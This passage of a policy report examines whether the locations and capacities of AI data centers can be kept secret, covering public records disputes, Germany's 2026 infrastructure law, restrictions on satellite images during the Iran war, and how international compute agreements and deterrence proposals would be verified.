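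Each state also has its own public records law, usually with exceptions for security plans and trade secrets. Companies can use the trade secret exception to withhold facts that have little to do with security. In 2021 a reporter for The Oregonian asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centers there used. The city called the figure a trade secret and went to court to keep it secret. About a year later it settled and released the numbers, which showed that the data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city's refusal had kept residents from learning this while Google was planning to expand.

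Developers also ask local officials to sign secrecy agreements while they negotiate over land, power and taxes. These agreements can hide a project's owner for months, but they are a poor security measure because the site may still be an empty field during the negotiations. By the time it holds billions of dollars' worth of chips, the owner has usually announced it, the permits are on file and the cooling equipment is visible from above. Companies have commercial reasons for the secrecy, such as keeping land prices down. It affects neighbors most, because they might have objected before the decision if they had known about the project.

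### Germany's new law

German politicians promised to withdraw far more. On January 29, 2026, weeks after the Berlin arson attack, the federal parliament passed a law on protecting critical infrastructure and a resolution on transparency. In the resolution, printed with the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (2026), parliament says that potential attackers must not have access to information on the location or layout of critical infrastructure. It asks the government to review publication duties, make fuller use of existing exceptions, remove published data wherever possible, and push for fewer duties at the European level.

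The law itself is much milder. Under the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the government should adopt a strategy for critical infrastructure that includes "considerations" on transparency duties. That provision sets no deadline and removes no record from public view. The energy association BDEW and the BDK made their proposals for more secrecy in April and September, after the law appeared in March, so both evidently thought that the main decisions were still ahead.

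The law's specific provisions mostly require companies to tell the government more. Operators of critical facilities must register details such as location and service area with federal authorities, and the first deadline is July 17, 2026. The law also adds a little secrecy by denying access to the files on how the interior ministry decides which services count as critical.

It may do little for AI data centers. Data storage and processing fall under information technology and telecommunications, a sector that the law exempts from many of its provisions. A facility usually counts as critical if it supplies at least 500,000 inhabitants. That test suits a power plant or a waterworks, but a data center used to train AI models doesn't supply a population in the same sense. The ministry can still designate individual facilities below the threshold.

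A February 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), *Veröffentlichung von Daten zu kritischer Infrastruktur (KRITIS) im Energie- und Telekommunikationssektor*, explains why a broad withdrawal would be difficult. European directives often let governments decide which data companies must publish, so Germany could probably cut some publication duties. It could not easily keep the public out of planning procedures, because these exist partly to let affected people defend their rights. Limits on private publishers would have to respect the basic rights of platform operators, the people who collect the information, and possibly users. The government would therefore find it hard to remove OpenStreetMap's or Epoch AI's records, even if it removed its own.

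The same paper reports a Berlin court ruling that challenges an argument mapmakers often make. Someone had requested infrastructure data from the authorities, arguing that private collections on the internet already contained it. The court rejected this, reasoning that official data are more likely to be correct and therefore still deserve protection.

The court has a point, but it applies much more to some details than to others. An official record adds almost nothing to a volunteer's map when a satellite image can confirm that a building is there. An official plan of a buried cable is far better than a volunteer's guess, because nobody can check the cable from above. RAND's uniqueness test would therefore work better if it also accounted for how reliable the other sources are.

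### Satellite images of the Gulf

The largest recent attempt to withhold information came during the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Planet Labs, an American company, photographs most of the earth's land every day and sells the pictures to news outlets, researchers and governments. On March 10, it began delaying the release of its images of the Middle East by two weeks (Arana, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026).

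In April Planet went further and said it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since March 9. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Planet told customers the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this. But Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* says the government had not contacted other providers. Planet still released some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

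Its competitor Vantor also restricted images but denied that the government had asked it to, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The difference between a request and a company's own policy may be small in practice. The US government is these companies' largest customer, as the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs pointed out in a New York Times essay, summarized in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

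Planet lifted the hold in early July. Its satellites had kept taking pictures throughout, and customers could now see the archive (SatNews, 2026). The roughly 250,000 released images showed damage to almost 800 military sites in Iran, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026).

In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told clients in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that for six months it had been unable to deliver high-resolution images of parts of the Middle East, and even of some places in Europe and North America, though the closed zones had recently shrunk. In late November Militarnyi described access to Planet's images as only partly restored. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that the limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images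 help to assess harm to civilians.

The European Union quietly delayed its own free satellite images. Its Copernicus program normally posts images within hours, but from March those of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank appeared more than 24 hours late. Bellingcat revealed this in October, and a week later the European Commission admitted that it was restricting images to protect European interests, but wouldn't say which areas were affected. In July the EU had announced a similar delay for the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, then declared the decision void two weeks later, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

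#### What Iran lost

The stated purpose was to keep Iran from using the pictures against American forces and their allies. Iran probably didn't lose much. According to Militarnyi, Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that after American companies stopped selling, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Russia could supply pictures too. On April 6, days after Planet's indefinite hold began, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a satellite image of a building that Iran had destroyed at an American camp in Kuwait. Tasnim clearly had a source, though it may have obtained the image before the hold.

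A delay can still have some military value. Ships, aircraft and troops move, so a picture that is two weeks old may be useless for attacking them. Recent pictures also show an attacker whether a strike succeeded. Some American soldiers may have been safer if Iran had to pay more for its images or wait longer for them, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

This reasoning doesn't apply to data centers, because they don't move, and a picture from before the war shows their location just as well as a new one. Iran's drones had also hit Amazon's sites in the Emirates on March 1, before the two-week delay began. A delay might keep an attacker from seeing the damage to a data center, but customers would notice the outage within minutes and complain about it in public.

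#### What everyone else lost

Journalists and aid groups had fewer alternatives than Iran. On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. Reporters used satellite images and videos to show that an American Tomahawk missile was probably responsible, and news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN. Under its new limits, Planet would have withheld this kind of satellite image. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said that a two-week delay makes it harder to establish facts while events are developing.

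Early in the war, satellite images also showed more damage to American bases than the government had admitted. Such images could help Iran assess its strikes and help Americans judge their government. The restrictions kept the images from both, or only from Americans if Iran had another supplier. The news outlets that lost access told TheWrap that the hold could significantly hamper their work (*Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*).

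Faked pictures were spreading at the same time. AI tools make it easy to add destroyed buildings to a real Google Earth image, and experts told DW that this had become far more common during the war with Iran. Nobody has shown that the restrictions caused the increase, but they did make the fakes harder to refute, because the best evidence against a fake is a real image from the same day.

The restrictions also made it harder to check AI data centers. The Federation of American Scientists checked Khazna's building in Ajman with free European images taken weeks or months apart, so a delay of a day would not have affected its work. But counting a site's cooling fans requires sharp commercial images. If Planet's and Vantor's limits covered the Emirates, as descriptions of the region suggest, outsiders were less able for much of the year to see whether Stargate's first 200 megawatts would be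 ready by the end of 2026, as its builders had promised.

The US government may want more control over satellite images in future. According to Militarnyi, the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

### Whether hiding slows weaker attackers

Hiding sites on public maps and images has failed against states in every case where the outcome is known. Ukraine kept hitting the Ryazan refinery, and Iran found both the Stargate campus and pictures of the bases it attacked. Hiding might still work against amateurs, who have no satellites, no allies and little money.

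The measures differ a lot in how much they would slow an amateur. Someone who finds a blur on one map service can open another in under a minute. Finding a volunteer's copy of HIFLD Open might take an hour. The governments that restricted satellite images were trying to stop the attackers most likely to have another supplier. The hold on those images would make almost no difference to an amateur, who is unlikely to spend hundreds of dollars on a new picture when an old one on Google Maps shows the same building.

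Records that were never public are harder to replace. If a permit office keeps a building's internal plans or the route of its power cable out of the public file from the start, an attacker has no old copy to find and no second map to compare. An amateur would have to get a job at the site, persuade an employee to talk, or do without the information. A state might manage either of the first two. This is the strongest argument for secrecy, and it applies much more to planning an attack than to choosing a target.

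There is little direct evidence that blurring images or withdrawing maps has stopped an amateur. In none of the documented plots against data centers or power grids did a would-be attacker give up because he couldn't find a site. Seth Pendley lacked a good plan of the Amazon site, so he drew his own. RAND's analysts judged that secrecy might deter someone with little time or money, but they had no case of it happening.

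Would-be attackers who give up rarely come to light, so secrecy may still have worked in some cases. Prosecutors could improve the record by asking arrested plotters which sources they tried first and what they failed to find. Without that evidence, an official who removes a map to stop amateurs is guessing how easily they get discouraged. Planners, reporters and residents lose the use of the map immediately.

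## Whether AI agreements can be checked with less public detail

No international agreement limits how much computing a country may use for AI, but researchers have proposed ways for governments to check one another's compliance if they signed one. These proposals rely much more on inspectors, confidential lists and intelligence agencies than on public maps.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition.

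### What a verifier has to know

The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to an international technical body. Each country would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, listing their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

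A verifier could start with much less detail, knowing only that a site exists, roughly how much computing it has room for, and when it grows. That is enough to notice that a large site is missing from a country's declaration and to decide where to send inspectors, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared chips are doing what their owner says from checking that there are no undeclared chips. It suggests security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of these requires a public map. Satellite images and open-source investigation can help find hidden sites, but the paper treats them as supplements because a determined state could get around them.

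The size of a group of chips matters a lot. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for how quickly a group could reach the treaty's limit, and their judgment of how useful satellite and aerial images would be for finding the group.

| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Usefulness of images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | High |
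| 1,000 | 12 days | Some |
| 100 | 4 months | None |
| 16 | 2 years | None |

Images become unreliable at around 1,000 chips, and a group of that size could break the limit in 12 days. Public maps can miss much larger sites. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with the equipment around them, and Epoch AI says its map misses many sites under 100 megawatts. Such a map could help check an agreement that covered only the largest campuses, but it would be little help with a treaty as strict as this one.

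### What images can supply

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images could reveal a data center's chips or power. If they were right, a verifier could use images to confirm that a site exists and is growing, but not to determine its capacity.

The Federation of American Scientists replied in 2026 that images allow broad estimates of capacity. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, for example, Epoch AI's methods gave about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. The federation also inferred that one substation had a capacity of about 150 megawatts, because it was about as large as another that the local utility had rated at 150. The utility later announced that the site would get 150 megawatts more.

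These examples support the Federation of American Scientists' claim about power, but they show how broad the estimates are. Suppose an agreement limited each site to 500 megawatts of computing equipment. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, an estimate of 550 megawatts would leave a verifier unsure whether the site was over the limit. The estimate would have to reach 700 megawatts for the bottom of its range to be at the limit (700 ÷ 1.4 = 500). Estimates this precise are good enough for requesting an inspection but not for accusing a country of cheating.

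The doubts about chips matter more for a limit on computing, because a company could replace its old chips with more efficient ones and gain a lot of computing power without changing anything a satellite can see. The Baker paper, which Heim later co-wrote, is consistent with these doubts because it gives images only a supporting role.

Growth is easier to check because a verifier has many chances to see a new data center before it opens. Most take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Heat may help show whether a finished site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes heat images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, sharp enough to pick out individual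 buildings.

Electricity use can also point to a data center, because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines that supply it are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to sites with unusual power use, which could include aluminum smelters, to check that none had become a secret data center.

### Four ways to share the information

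Governments could leave the mapping of AI data centers to public mapmakers, publish only approximate or delayed details, keep the details in a confidential register, or rely on their intelligence agencies.

| Design | Who can check the result | What an attacker gains | What fails if the gatekeeper is biased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication | Anyone with images and some skill | The location and size of every site on the map | Little, because others can repeat the work |
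| Coarse or delayed publication | Skilled analysts | An approximate location or an old image, often enough to find a large site | Errors last longer, because fewer people can spot them |
| Confidential register open to inspectors | Inspectors and some member governments | Nothing, unless the register leaks or a member is the attacker | Violations by favored countries can stay hidden |
| National intelligence | The country that collected it | Nothing, unless that country is the attacker | Other countries can't tell a false accusation from a true one |

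Full publication is the hardest approach to manipulate, but a state that wanted to cheat could use the map to see which of its sites outsiders had missed. There may be many such sites, since Epoch AI's map probably misses about half of the world's AI computing. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem with verification methods. Experts can test a published method and come to trust it, but a cheater can also study how to fool it. The researchers suggest publishing some methods and keeping others confidential. Verifiers could likewise publish the sites a country had declared and keep the ones they suspected confidential.

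#### What a county name gives away

Epoch AI's own experience suggests that a coarse location can be enough to find a data center. A news report said that Amazon was building data centers in a US county. The team searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon site it had already studied in another state.

Few mapmakers would blur a location to the county level, since most American counties cover more than 1,000 square kilometers. Even that wouldn't have hidden the campus, so blurring does little to hide a large, distinctive site.

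The team had practice and knew what this company's buildings look like. An amateur might have picked out the wrong ones.

Disclosing only national totals would hide locations much better. In an early stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers, while other countries would disclose only how many large ones they have. But outsiders can't check a total without finding the sites themselves.

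Delaying the publication of images would do less damage to an agreement. If mapmakers held back each image for six months, outsiders would usually still see a new campus before it opened. They couldn't detect a forbidden training run at a finished site, but they couldn't do so with up-to-date images either, because 100,000 chips need only three hours to complete the run and the building looks the same throughout.

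#### The nuclear precedent

Governments have used confidential lists to check weapons agreements before. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, included a classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams.

The closest working model for an AI register is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Its standard agreement with governments requires it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and Scher and colleagues say staff who leak them face criminal penalties.

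The agency has its own satellite image analysts, and governments also give it images and documents. Such material helped it investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. The agency keeps much of its evidence confidential but publishes regular, detailed reports on its conclusions.

The locations of nuclear power plants are publicly known, so the IAEA's confidentiality mostly protects what goes on inside them. An AI agreement could likewise make the existence and rough size of large data centers public, while giving chip counts, serial numbers and records of use only to inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting what even the inspectors learn by having them examine a few randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

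The nuclear record also shows the limits of a register. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. North Korea eventually left the treaty that the IAEA was checking. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow, where IAEA inspectors had worked for years. Keeping the IAEA's files confidential did not protect those sites from states with their own intelligence.

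#### Who controls the inspections

Under the draft AI treaty, a surprise inspection would need the consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. As written, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. This weakness can be easy to miss when the treaty is compared to the IAEA.

The two countries would have some protection against each other, because the technical body would have to pass everything it received to both of them. Smaller countries would have no right to that information and would have to trust the two governments that have the most to gain from cheating. A public map wouldn't give a smaller country access to inspect a site, but the country could use it to ask whether a new campus had been declared.

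Thieves would also want the register, because it would list the exact contents of groups of chips far too small for any public map. A country could reduce this danger by handing over only a cryptographic hash of each entry, made with random text so that nobody could guess the original. It would reveal the full entry when inspectors chose that site at random. The hash would stop the country from changing an entry later, but it wouldn't expose a site that the country had left out.

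Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers to reveal such omissions, and would offer them asylum. Relying on whistleblowers makes sense because many people have to know about a large data center, but it again depends on officials acting on the reports.

#### Relying on spies

Governments fall back on intelligence when they can't agree on inspections. The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on its territory, so the arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and spying. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The draft AI treaty contains the same promise and a ban on deliberate concealment. A country could comply with both and leave its data centers off public maps, because its rivals would still see them by satellite.

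Most countries have no such satellites. Baker and colleagues suggest that a smaller country might trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States, since each has an interest in doing so. This is plausible as long as the two countries are rivals. This arrangement would fail if both preferred to overlook each other's violations, or if one of them protected an ally.

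False accusations are the other danger. In February 2003 the US secretary of state showed the UN Security Council satellite images as evidence of Iraqi chemical weapons that turned out not to exist. Independent analysts with their own images can't always settle such a dispute, but they can show that a building has another likely use. This is the best argument for keeping some public mapping even if governments do most of the checking in private.

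### When checking and targeting are the same act

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which the verifier and the attacker, treated so far as different parties, are the same. They expect a country whose rival is close to superintelligence to sabotage the rival's project rather than wait to be dominated. In the extreme case, it might attack the rival's data centers.

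They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already exists. Each country would hold back because it expected others to wreck any attempt to race ahead. This works only if countries can see what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that the arrangement keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable".

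A public map would add little to what the United States and China can see. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. The map would be more useful to small states and people outside government, but this proposal is not meant for them. Hendrycks and colleagues want only governments that weigh the consequences to take part, and they want to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. A public map cannot be restricted to the governments they have in mind.

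The proposal also depends on countries knowing what each data center is used for. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to spare those that only run consumer services, and to let rivals inspect sites to check. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed planes fly over to show that they weren't hiding missiles. But a data center looks much the same from above whether its chips are used to train a dangerous model or to answer homework questions, so the map would help a country find a target without giving it the information that might persuade it not to attack.

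Public estimates could still calm fears. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumors alone can make a country fear that its rival is preparing to pull ahead. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 is useful evidence against a rumor that the campus is about to overtake American data centers. But an overestimate of a Chinese site's computing power could strengthen the case for sabotage.

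#### What the critics say

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable guides to a country's AI progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had let the company do more with less hardware, which counting data centers would not have revealed. Observers could also see a stock of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service and wrongly conclude that a country is racing to superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions the assumption that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

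MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage would stop a rival's progress. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary of the debate, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

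Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that threats of sabotage would push countries to accept inspections. They do draw a red line at AI systems that carry out AI research entirely on their own. They say that in most projections such systems would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

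They are right that their proposal didn't create the visibility problem. But their red line makes public maps even less relevant, because a company could cross it by automating its research inside existing buildings, leaving nothing new to photograph. Detecting that would take inspectors, informants or spies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code at a site and report only whether the project was breaking the rules. That would distinguish permitted from prohibited work without exposing trade secrets, provided that both sides trusted the inspecting system and the hardware it ran on.

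#### A register as a target list

MIRI's draft treaty has the same problem. It would let a country disable another's AI hardware, by military force as a last resort, to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips in fewer places is that the sites are "easier to surveil and disable". The register that shows whether a country is complying would also show what to destroy if it stopped complying, and the United States and China would each have the other's register.

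A country that feared an attack would then have a reason to leave its most important site off the register. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they exchanged coordinates under START I. But each had missile submarines at sea, whose positions stayed secret, so neither could disarm the other by attacking the listed sites. AI computing has no obvious equivalent. Spreading chips across many small sites would come closest, but the draft treaty forbids it because inspectors couldn't monitor them all.

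The two proposals differ on where data centers should be. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities, so that an attack wouldn't endanger many people. Scher and colleagues don't require this, because they think a data center could probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings, and many are already near cities. A remote campus would be safer for the public but easier to pick out in a satellite image. If governments start to treat data centers as legitimate targets, people living near one will have a strong claim to know it is there, and they couldn't learn this from a confidential register.
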